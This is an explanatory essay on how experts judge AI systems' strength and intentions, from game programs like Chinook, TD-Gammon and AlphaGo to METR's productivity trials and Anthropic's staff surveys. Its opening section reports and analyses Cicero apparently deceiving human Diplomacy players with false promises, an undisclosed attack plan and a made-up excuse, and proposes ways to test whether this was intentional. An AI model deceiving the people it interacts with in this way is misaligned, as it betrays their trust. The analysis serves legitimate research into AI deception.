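Meta's *AI Gameplay* page presented honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game transcripts and found messages that look dishonest. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed it. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, then explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

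Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition deliberately leaves open whether a program has beliefs or goals. This is sensible for anyone deciding whether to rely on a program's promises, because a false promise does the same damage whether or not the program planned it. But a few striking transcripts can't establish how often Cicero deceived people, and the later measurements suggest that it broke specific promises less often than people did.

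The cause matters more to someone trying to predict when such an excuse will appear again. Cicero's plans consisted only of moves in the game, so the excuse about a girlfriend can't have been part of one. The language model had learned from people's messages and probably wrote what a person might write after an absence. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. That could be true, but any such help would be a side effect.

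The North Sea messages are harder to explain away. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack with Germany when it reassured England. But Cicero made a new plan at every message, so it could have dropped the attack and then returned to it. Its filters also suggest a more troubling explanation. One of them predicted how the other players would respond to a message and rejected messages that would make Cicero's plan less successful. It would probably have rejected a warning to England, but might have allowed a reassuring message. Another filter was meant to stop messages that contradicted the plan, but it caught only 65% of them in tests.

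### How to test for an aim

A log of Cicero's plans at each message could settle part of the North Sea dispute. If the plan already included the attack when Cicero reassured England, the message was false from the start. If the attack entered the plan later, the promise matched the plan when Cicero made it, and Cicero broke it afterward. The log would also need to include the filter's predictions. If Cicero predicted that England would leave itself open after the message, and the message passed the filter for that reason, it would be fair to say that Cicero misled England on purpose. This check is much harder with a program that keeps no readable plan, such as AlphaStar.

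If a program acts to achieve an aim, its behaviour should change when the action no longer serves that aim. Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's plans after three different replies to a truce it had offered England while playing France. When England agreed, Cicero planned to withdraw its fleet and move its armies away from the coast. When England refused, it planned to attack. When England agreed but asked it to leave two valuable territories undefended, it planned to withdraw the fleet but keep its armies in place. So its plans depended on what it expected England to do, at least in this example, which its builders chose.

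The same method could test whether Cicero reassured England in order to attack. Researchers could restart the game just before the message, with the French fleet too far away to reach the North Sea, and have Cicero generate its message to England many times. If it reassured England about as often as it does with the fleet in range, the attack was probably not the reason. They would need to change as little else as possible, since a different board might also change what a sensible ally would say.

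A player can test an impression of intention by using it to predict new behaviour. Suppose a player thinks Cicero holds grudges. Its design gives some reason to doubt this, but it did take account of past messages and recent moves, so something similar might emerge. The player could pick ten future situations in which a program with a grudge would attack 90% of the time and one without would attack half the time. If Cicero attacked in nine of them, that result would be about 40 times as probable if the player was right as if he was wrong. If it attacked in only five, the result would be about 165 times as probable if he was wrong. He has to choose the situations and write down his predictions beforehand, because after the game he could explain almost any attack as a grudge.

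## When do experts judge a machine's strength well, and when badly?

Claims about a program's strength are easier to check than claims about its intentions, because more games or better engines usually settle them. But opponents give their verdicts long before that, often with great confidence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. The two expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting people's errors of judgement and Klein had studied firefighters whose quick judgements were very good, but they found that they mostly agreed.

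"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which the expert matches a situation to a pattern in memory. This works only if the same signs reliably go with the same outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, and by one estimate a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Poker also qualifies, because good decisions reliably improve a player's chances even though any one of them can lose through bad luck. Long-range political forecasting doesn't, because events are too irregular for anyone to learn the signs.

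Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under certain conditions. An expert's confidence is weak evidence that those conditions were met, because a wrong intuition feels much like a right one. Kahneman and Klein write that most experts are skilled at some parts of their work but not others, and have trouble telling where their skill ends.

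### Judging a move and judging a machine

A grandmaster has judged many thousands of positions and seen what happened next. He has also played hundreds of people whose ratings he knew, so he can probably estimate a human opponent's strength fairly well. He has much less practice with machines. Each one may be a new kind of player, he may play it only five times, and he may never find out whether his estimate was right. Signs he learned from playing people can also mislead him. For example, a shrinking lead usually means that a human is in trouble, but AlphaGo gave up points to make a win safer.

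Marion Tinsley's warning to Jonathan Schaeffer in 1990, "You're going to regret that", was a judgement of the first kind. Tinsley wrote in his notes that by the next move he had seen through to the end of the game and knew he would win. Schaeffer had heard that Tinsley, as a young man, studied checkers eight hours a day, five days a week, and had listened to him recite games from the 1940s, sometimes with the opponent, date and place. When Schaeffer asked what made him so strong, Tinsley could only say that he "knew" the right move. Checkers has fixed rules and Tinsley had decades of practice, so Kahneman and Klein would expect his intuition to work.

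But Tinsley's warning was about a position, and it would have been just as true if a human had made the move, so it was weak evidence of how strong Schaeffer's program, Chinook, was. Tinsley was the best player in the world, and although he won that game and with it their 14-game match, Chinook drew the other 13 games.

Tinsley also claimed he would never lose a match to Chinook while he was healthy. He won their 1992 match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In 1994 he resigned a rematch after six draws, citing his health, and doctors diagnosed him with cancer a week later. The matches never properly tested his forecast, however well he judged checkers positions.

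### No scale above one's own level

A player who keeps losing to a machine knows that it is stronger but has little evidence of how much stronger. If the machine leads by 400 Elo points, he has a 39% chance of losing ten games out of ten. With a lead of 800 points the chance is 91%, and with 1,200 points it is 99%. Ten straight losses therefore barely distinguish a lead of 800 points from one of 1,200. Studying the moves may not help either, because the player would have to understand why one excellent move is better than another.

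An expert can mistake a machine that is only well above his level for one that is nearly perfect, as Lee Sedol did with AlphaGo. He can also underestimate how much room there is above his own level. Go handicaps offer a way to measure that room, because the gap can be counted in the extra stones the weaker player needs to make the games even.

Long before programs were strong, Go professionals commonly guessed that they would need two to four stones against a perfect player, extrapolating from handicap games between humans. Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo with a two-stone handicap is a partial check on those guesses. Three games are too few to determine the right handicap precisely. But if he needs about two stones against KataGo, then two would be enough against a perfect player only if KataGo were already close to perfect, so three or four looks more plausible.

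The comparison isn't exact. Perfect play, in the strict sense, assumes the opponent won't make mistakes, so a perfect player who was behind would have no reason to set traps. A program that set good traps might therefore overcome a handicap against a human more easily than a perfect player would.

### Losing, and knowing that one has lost

Knowing the result biases experts' judgments in favour of the winner. Kahneman and Klein recommend an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and then lists the reasons, because people think of more criticisms when they believe an outcome is certain. Similarly, a player who has just lost to a machine can easily think of reasons why he was bound to lose, most of which will make the machine sound stronger, just as he can easily find reasons why it was weak if he wins.

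The result of a game may itself depend on what the player believed about the machine. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them. Similarly, Kasparov resigned a drawn position because he trusted Deep Blue's calculations, so his belief in the machine helped produce a loss that seemed to confirm that belief.

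Short matches can also make a machine look stronger or weaker than it is. In the 1992 checkers match, Tinsley's 20½ to 18½ win over Chinook corresponds to a lead of only about 18 Elo points, with a 95% interval from roughly −25 to +60. The score slightly overstates his lead, because Chinook froze 27 minutes into the 18th game and its team had to resign, according to Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992).

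Fatigue usually makes a machine look stronger than it is, because the player's mistakes help it win. But a player who knows he is tired may underrate the machine by blaming fatigue for everything. Tinsley trailed Chinook by two wins to one after 14 games in 1992, and blamed jet lag and lack of sleep. "A London fog rolled in on me, and I made mistakes," he told Sports Illustrated. This may be true, but he had lost only five games in the previous four decades and had surely been tired before, so it's hard to believe that Chinook's strength had nothing to do with it.

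Shock has a similar effect to fatigue if it makes players try desperate plans, as the team playing against Libratus did when it reraised with every hand. Shock also affects a player's verdict on the machine. Kahneman and Klein explain that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. A player asked how strong a machine is may instead answer how surprised he was to lose, which depends partly on how weak he expected it to be.

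Pride tends to make players underrate a machine before a match. After a loss, it can lead them either to make excuses or to praise the machine, since losing to a brilliant program is less embarrassing than losing to a mediocre one. Courtesy usually biases their remarks in favour of whoever they are talking to. Pride and courtesy probably affect what players say more than what they think, so a private bet or a written estimate may be more informative than a remark at a press conference.

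### BKG 9.8 and the world champion

In July 1979, the day after Luigi Villa won the world backgammon championship in Monte Carlo, he lost an exhibition match 7–1 to BKG 9.8, a computer program written by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University. In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their pieces around a board, and a piece standing alone can be hit and sent back to the start. A player can also offer to double the stake, and an opponent who refuses loses the game at the current stake. Villa and BKG played to seven points for $5,000.

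Hardly anyone had taken the backgammon program seriously, and Gammonoid, the robot that spoke for it, had got tangled in the curtain at the opening ceremony. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, wrote that spectators "came to laugh" and then saw it play steadily, with mistakes so subtle that only the best players noticed them.

Some people had made sensible forecasts. *Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) reports that the former world champion Paul Magriel, who had helped improve the program and had played against it, gave it a 35 to 40% chance of winning. The bookmakers offered 3 to 2 on the machine and 1 to 2 on Villa, which gives the machine a chance of about 37.5% after removing their profit margin. Neither forecast implied that the program was much better than a good intermediate player, who Berliner thought would win such a short match about a third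 of the time.

For the same reason, BKG's win was weak evidence that it was as good as Villa. A program equal to him would have won half the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 0.5 to 0.33, or 1.5. Someone who put the odds of equality at 1 to 20 before the match should have raised them only to about 1 to 13. The 7–1 score adds a little more evidence, but because of doubling, the match lasted just five games.

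Berliner went through those games a few weeks later. BKG had failed to make the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a choice, while Villa's play had been technically correct almost throughout. In the third game, BKG accepted a double that the experts thought it should have refused, then won after Villa had some bad rolls. In the last game, BKG fell behind, but over the next 12 turns each, its rolls totaled 31 pips (steps of movement) more than Villa's. An advantage at least that large should occur only about 7% of the time. BKG still had only about a 20% chance of winning when it rolled a double six and took its last four pieces off the board to win.

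In *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*, a reporter asked how a program not quite as good as its creator, Berliner, had beaten the world champion, Villa, so badly. Berliner attributed the win to the dice. He had already told Villa that they both knew Villa was the better player. The remark was courteous, but his analysis supports it.

Berliner's praise for individual moves needs more caution. He called some of them truly outstanding, considering that a machine had made them. By that standard, a good but ordinary move can seem outstanding. He also gave BKG the 80 positions in which Villa had had a choice, and it chose a different move in 29. Berliner thought BKG's choice was clearly better in one and clearly worse in seven, and said he would need stronger players than himself to judge the other 21.

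### TD-Gammon and the backgammon experts

Twelve years later, backgammon experts assessed a much stronger program, TD-Gammon. Bill Robertie, another former world champion, played a 31-game session against version 1.0 in October 1991. After going through the games, he estimated that it would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against a world-class player. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, also gives Robertie's estimates for BKG and a later version of TD-Gammon:

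| Program | Result against leading players | Robertie's estimate, in points per game against world-class players |
|---|---|---|
| BKG 9.8, 1979 | Won a match 7–1 | −0.3 to −0.4 |
| TD-Gammon 1.0, 1991 | Lost 13 points over 51 games | −0.2 to −0.25 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, 1993 | Lost one point over 40 games | Within a few hundredths of level |

The program with the best result gets the lowest estimate. Robertie's estimate for BKG also fits Berliner's own description of the program as an advanced intermediate player.

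Tesauro notes that version 1.0's results agree with Robertie's estimate. This is weak confirmation, because Robertie's own session probably supplied most of the 51 games. Even if luck typically changed a game's result by only two points, it would change the average over 51 games by about 0.28 points, more than the program's average loss.

Rollouts provide a better check. To compare two moves, a computer plays out each resulting position thousands of times with different dice, then compares the average results. *TD Gammon*, an encyclopedia article on the program, gives the points that each side lost through mistakes in the 40 games between Robertie and version 2.1:

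| Kind of decision | TD-Gammon's loss per game | Robertie's loss per game |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the pieces | 0.163 | 0.188 |
| Doubling | 0.013 | 0.081 |
| Total | 0.176 | 0.269 |

TD-Gammon played better than Robertie by nearly a tenth of a point per game, although it narrowly lost the session. Robertie's estimate of its strength was close but slightly too low. He also predicted that TD-Gammon would be the favourite against any human in a long session, because it never got tired or careless. He listed small doubling errors among its few faults, and he may have been right about them without noticing that he made more himself.

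Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked players, went further and said that TD-Gammon's positional judgement was "far better than mine". He thought he was still better only in small technical areas. But Woolsey had analysed dozens of its games and used rollouts on all the difficult decisions. His verdict was therefore based partly on rollout results, so rollouts aren't fully independent confirmation of it.

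The program that runs a rollout also makes mistakes, and TD-Gammon itself ran some of the best-known rollouts. Many of the program's errors probably cancel out, because it plays both sides and finishes every game. Tesauro says that even programs of intermediate strength had given reliable results in most normal positions. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) later reported that TD-Gammon surpassed the best humans when it looked a few moves ahead.

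The same experts had been wrong about some opening moves. For 30 years nearly all of them played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong position next turn. Moving one of the two rearmost pieces forward a step did better in TD-Gammon's rollouts. A few top players tried this and did well in tournaments, and slotting almost disappeared. Before the rollouts, experts could easily have taken TD-Gammon's choice for a beginner's mistake.

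Those three rolls come up in one opening out of five, so experts had plenty of practice with them, but they lacked clear feedback. If luck shifts the result of a game by two points, a player would need at least 1,600 games from the same position to notice that a move was losing him a tenth of a point. Robertie and two other commentators approved a move from the 1988 World Cup final that a TD-Gammon rollout later rated nearly a tenth of a point worse than another.

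Robertie and Woolsey had several advantages over the professionals who judged AlphaGo from its games against Fan Hui. They studied the version they were judging, it was close to their own level, and rollouts gave them feedback that game results couldn't, because those depend partly on the dice. Backgammon players are also used to the idea that a good decision can lead to a loss.

### Estimating strength from the moves

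A program can now do part of this work automatically, at least for human players. Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, estimated the ranks of players on a Go server from the records of their games. They divided the players into 11 groups, from moderately strong amateurs up to the server's top rank. Their method combines three measurements:

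- a strength score for each move, from a neural network that other researchers had trained on human games;
- the probability that players at each of ten levels would choose the move, according to a version of KataGo trained to imitate them;
- the number of points the move lost, according to the ordinary KataGo.

| Games examined | Correct group | Correct group or one next to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 82.8% |
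| 5 | 64.8% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 79.6% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 100% |

Guessing at random would score about 9% in the first column. The previous best method scored 71% after 10 games and 84% after 20. Kuboki and colleagues didn't test human judges on the same records, so we can't say whether a professional would do better.

Leaving out the points lost made almost no difference to the Go results, but leaving out the imitation of human players lowered the accuracy after ten games to 73%. A player's choice of moves was therefore more informative than KataGo's estimate of the points those moves lost. The imitation of fairly weak players was especially useful for separating the strongest groups, because it gave the very best players' moves particularly low probabilities. An expert's surprise at a move may carry some information about strength for the same reason.

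But the method learned from human games what surprising moves mean. A machine might make moves that no human would choose, either because it is much stronger or because it is weak in an unusual way. The method also has no group above the server's top rank, so it would have to put AlphaGo Zero in the same group as a very good human. Human experts have the same problem with opponents above the top of their scale, although the method is much more consistent than they are below that level.

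### When the score and the rating disagree

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, researchers have compared people's ratings of AI partners with the scores the people and AIs achieved together. Players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints to help them play cards in the right order. A team scores between 0 and 25.

For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play four games with one AI and four with another, without telling them which was which. The first game with each was practice. The players then rated each partner on teamwork, including whether they trusted it and understood its intentions.

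The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the AI was 0.35. Leaving out a program that moved at random, which played terribly and got the lowest ratings, reduced it to 0.20. At 0.20, differences in score account for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. A 2021 Hanabi study, which Siu also led, had already found that people didn't necessarily prefer the AI that helped them score more.

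A program trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners averaged 16.4 points when paired with a range of other programs. A simpler program that followed hand-written rules averaged 10.4. People rated the two similarly.

Obvious blunders seem to have mattered a great deal. The players could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the AI played a card, the AI already had enough information to determine that the card couldn't be played. Such moves were rare when the programs played one another. Among the programs that didn't play at random, one more obviously wasteful discard per hundred actions was associated with a rating nine points lower, out of 35. This is only a correlation, and programs that blundered more may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that a partner can play well overall and still get a poor rating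 for a few obvious mistakes.

These ratings don't directly measure how well experts judge an opponent's strength. Most of the players weren't experts, and Siu and colleagues left the question of whether the AI was playing well out of the teamwork rating. A person may reasonably dislike a strong partner whose moves they can't follow. The score from three games is also noisy, which weakens any correlation between it and the ratings. Still, someone who says that an AI was good to play with may be describing how easy it was to understand rather than how well it scored.

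## Do experts judge today's general AI systems any better?

A chess or backgammon program does one thing, and every game it plays has a result. General AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, do mathematics, write software and answer questions about almost anything. Experts seldom compete against these systems. Instead, they set problems for them or work with them, so the tasks vary from one expert to the next and there is no shared score to check the experts' judgments against. An expert who sets a problem has to decide whether the answer is correct, while one who works with the system also has the harder task of imagining how the work would have gone without it.

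### Thirty mathematicians and o4-mini

In May 2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley, California. It wanted to finish the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, the mathematicians spent two days devising problems they could solve but OpenAI's model o4-mini could not. Each problem the model could not solve earned its author $7,500.

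Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia who helped lead the meeting, gave the model what he called a good PhD-level problem, one that experts would recognise as an open question in number theory. The model looked up related work, tried a simpler version and gave a correct answer within about ten minutes. "That's what a scientist does," Ono told the others. He later said that such models already outperformed most of the best graduate students in the world, and that some colleagues thought they were approaching genius.

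When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. This low score doesn't show that Ono was wrong, because the problems were chosen to be hard for AI. Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill* explains that the group was collecting problems that o4-mini couldn't solve. If a model solves half of the problems people try on it, and they keep only the ones it fails, it will score close to zero on the finished test. The mathematicians found ten problems that o4-mini couldn't solve, but Scientific American doesn't say how many they tried, so we can't infer from their astonishment or the 5% what share of such problems the model could solve.

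The three easier tiers, which range from undergraduate to research level, are a fairer check. By April 2025 o4-mini could solve about 20% of their questions. That is far from genius, although a good graduate student would probably fail most of these questions too, because they come from so many areas of mathematics.

Ono's description of how the model worked deserves more doubt than his account of what it achieved. He could see its reasoning only as text on a screen, and text from a model trained on human writing may well sound like a mathematician's even when the argument has gaps. The answer was also labelled a "mystery number" in the model's output, and a correct number doesn't prove the reasoning valid. Another participant, Yang Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, was just as impressed but warned that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation", because its answers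 all sounded so confident.

Ono also worked as a freelance consultant for Epoch AI, which had received funding from OpenAI. That is a reason for some caution, but participants at the meeting had the opposite incentive, since they earned money only when the model failed. The press exaggerated more than Ono did. Live Science republished the story under the headline *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, which ignored the ten problems the model couldn't solve.

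In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). AI agents have also solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at OpenAI's offices in August 2026, in which he described a possible future where human expertise in mathematics disappears.

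So the talk of genius overstated o4-mini's ability, but the mathematicians were right about how quickly the models were improving. They were comparing o4-mini with what AI could do a year earlier, much as the poker player Jason Les had compared Claudico with its predecessor. That comparison was a better basis for a forecast than a single striking answer. But they couldn't know from it that the improvement would continue, since they would have been just as stunned that weekend if progress had stopped the following month.

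### When the examiners were wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a test made up of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. Contributors commonly took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve each problem. The organisers asked for the hardest problems the contributors could think of, but unlike the mathematicians in Berkeley, they didn't reject a problem because an AI could solve it.

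GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web, and 46 when it couldn't. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong. When the organisers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every such case. Each uncorrected error would have lowered its score by two percentage points.

The specialists had written the questions themselves, in their own fields, so they were about as likely as any expert to mark the answers correctly. But Astra was at least as accurate as they were. Suppose the examiners are wrong on 6% of problems and the system on 2%, and they are hardly ever wrong on the same problem. The examiners will then be wrong in about three-quarters of their disagreements with the system. If the system failed 40% of the time, the same examiners would be wrong in only about one disagreement in eight,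 and they could safely assume that they were right.

Rechecking only the disagreements misses cases where a specialist and Astra made the same mistake, because the marking would count the answer as correct. Such cases should be rare when answers are hard to guess, but they are a little more likely here because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems. An examiner might also defer too easily to a confident machine, as He feared, but that is less of a worry here because the specialists could redo the calculation and compare numbers.

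Chandra and colleagues also have the impression that today's agents don't share physicists' "taste" in problems and are poor at switching to a related but easier problem when the original one proves too hard. They acknowledge that they can't quantify these observations and that other researchers may have had different experiences. The 50 problems can't confirm this impression, because the specialists had already chosen the problems and made them precise.

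### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Someone who has finished a piece of work with AI can't go back and do it for the first time without AI, so they can't directly check how much AI helped. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that measured how much this matters.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers to work on 246 tasks in large, established projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

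Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but it had actually increased the time by 19%. Doing the work changed their estimate by only four percentage points, although their forecast had been off by more than 40.

Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Poker researchers addressed a similar problem by playing every deal twice with the cards swapped. Assigning the tasks at random also makes the comparison fair on average, but only someone who adds up all the times can see the result. The developers may also have mistaken easier work for faster work, since waiting for a model to write code takes less effort than writing it.

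The slowdown doesn't apply to all programmers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial of 96 Google engineers, which found that AI reduced the time spent on a complex task by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. METR's developers probably had less to gain because they knew their projects so well. More generally, METR's trial shows that skilled people can be confidently wrong about even the direction of an effect on their own work.

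### What happened with later tools

METR began another trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that developers who returned from the original study now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect.

The true speed-up is probably larger. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those people gained the most from AI, the trial missed the biggest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long any single task had taken.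 METR thinks AI was probably speeding up open-source developers by late 2025, but it considers these data too unreliable to say how much.

A developer who turns down paid work to avoid giving up AI gives stronger evidence than one who only praises it. But this is evidence that the developer prefers AI, and people can prefer a tool because it makes the work more pleasant, as the Hanabi players seem to have preferred partners whose play they could follow.

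In METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that it increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both figures can be right. If AI lets someone make a chart in ten minutes that nobody would have spent a day on, the work is much faster without being worth much more.

The respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. They weren't the people in the trial, and they were asked about value rather than speed, so the slowdown doesn't prove them wrong. But METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group METR studied, and METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier results. If so, the answers depended partly on what people had read about AI, not only on what it had done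 for them.

### Anthropic asks its staff

Anthropic has used impressions like these to help decide whether its models have become dangerously capable. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that reaches this threshold needs extra safeguards, including a detailed case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

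When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its automated tests could no longer rule out that the model was good enough to replace a researcher. On one suite of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have been strong evidence that it wasn't, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, which it describes in the model's system card, the report it publishes with each new model.

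Survey participants were asked whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of those last five had given other answers that conflicted with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In its risk report, Anthropic then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

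That wasn't quite accurate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic's follow-up. METR had several other criticisms:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have ticked it, although a 40% chance is far from ruling something out.
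- The survey's introduction said that it would help to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged employees towards a low answer.
- Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers suggested a high risk.

The last point is more serious than the "minor issue" METR called it. If most of the five had misunderstood the threshold, some of the other 11 probably had too, perhaps by imagining a harder one. The follow-up left them out, so it could only lower the count. METR also doubted that people could give well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work, because of its own trial's findings.

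METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a scientific field.

The employees were probably better at comparing versions than at forecasting replacement. None of them thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than the one before it, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software tasks, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, which is consistent with their judgment. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, however, the scores were 13.6%, 37.6% and 68.8%, so the later step was larger. People who program with a model all day can notice how well it programs, but they may miss improvements elsewhere.

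Anthropic repeated the survey in April 2026 for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gives the results in that model's system card.

| Model | People surveyed | Already a replacement | Might be within three months | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 | 3 | The five who gave these answers |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 | 4 | None |

Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.6 on most of the research tasks, yet almost the same share of employees thought it was at or near the threshold. The survey had so few respondents that it could easily have missed a real change. Anthropic wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had before. That may be true, but it assumes that the earlier, one-sided follow-up had made people's answers more accurate. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short mainly because of its own daily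 use of the model and examples of the model's failures.

### From faster employees to faster progress

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The average answer was about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it isn't clear what this means. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour they work now. The Decoder reports that the median was also four times in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, but that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and cited METR's research.

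Even a real fourfold productivity gain wouldn't make the models improve four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic calculated that AI had increased the overall pace of progress by a factor of less than two, and that doubling the pace through productivity gains would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one employees reported.

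In Mythos Preview's first weeks, Anthropic employees made several claims that the model had delivered a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic checked, each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is a familiar mistake, since a good result looks much the same whoever had the idea. But Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only the positive claims. A wider check might also have found contributions that nobody had noticed.

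In its review of the February report, METR had warned that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could replace a researcher. By August 2026 Anthropic was using a threshold that addressed this, which was progress at twice the pace before AI sped it up. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had not reached this threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident" than before. Anthropic was less certain still in the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it gave a central estimate just below twice the earlier pace and admitted that the true figure might plausibly be above twice.

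In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. After reading the private version of the report, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

### METR's inside look at Anthropic

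METR's fuller assessment, published the same day in November 2026, relied much less on employees' sense of their own speed. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

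The main evidence was an index that combines the scores from many benchmarks. It works rather like an Elo rating, with the benchmarks in the role of opponents: a model earns a higher number by doing well on tests that other models find hard. METR then compared how steeply the number had risen in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

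Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The index also provides little evidence about messy work without clear answers, where Anthropic's employees had found the models weakest.

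This is the closest that general AI systems come to a shared score, and it shows that the models improved faster, but it can't show why. METR is confident that extra computing power doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That estimate is itself an expert impression, though from people who had seen far more evidence than the employees in the surveys. They also don't seem to have simply found what they expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

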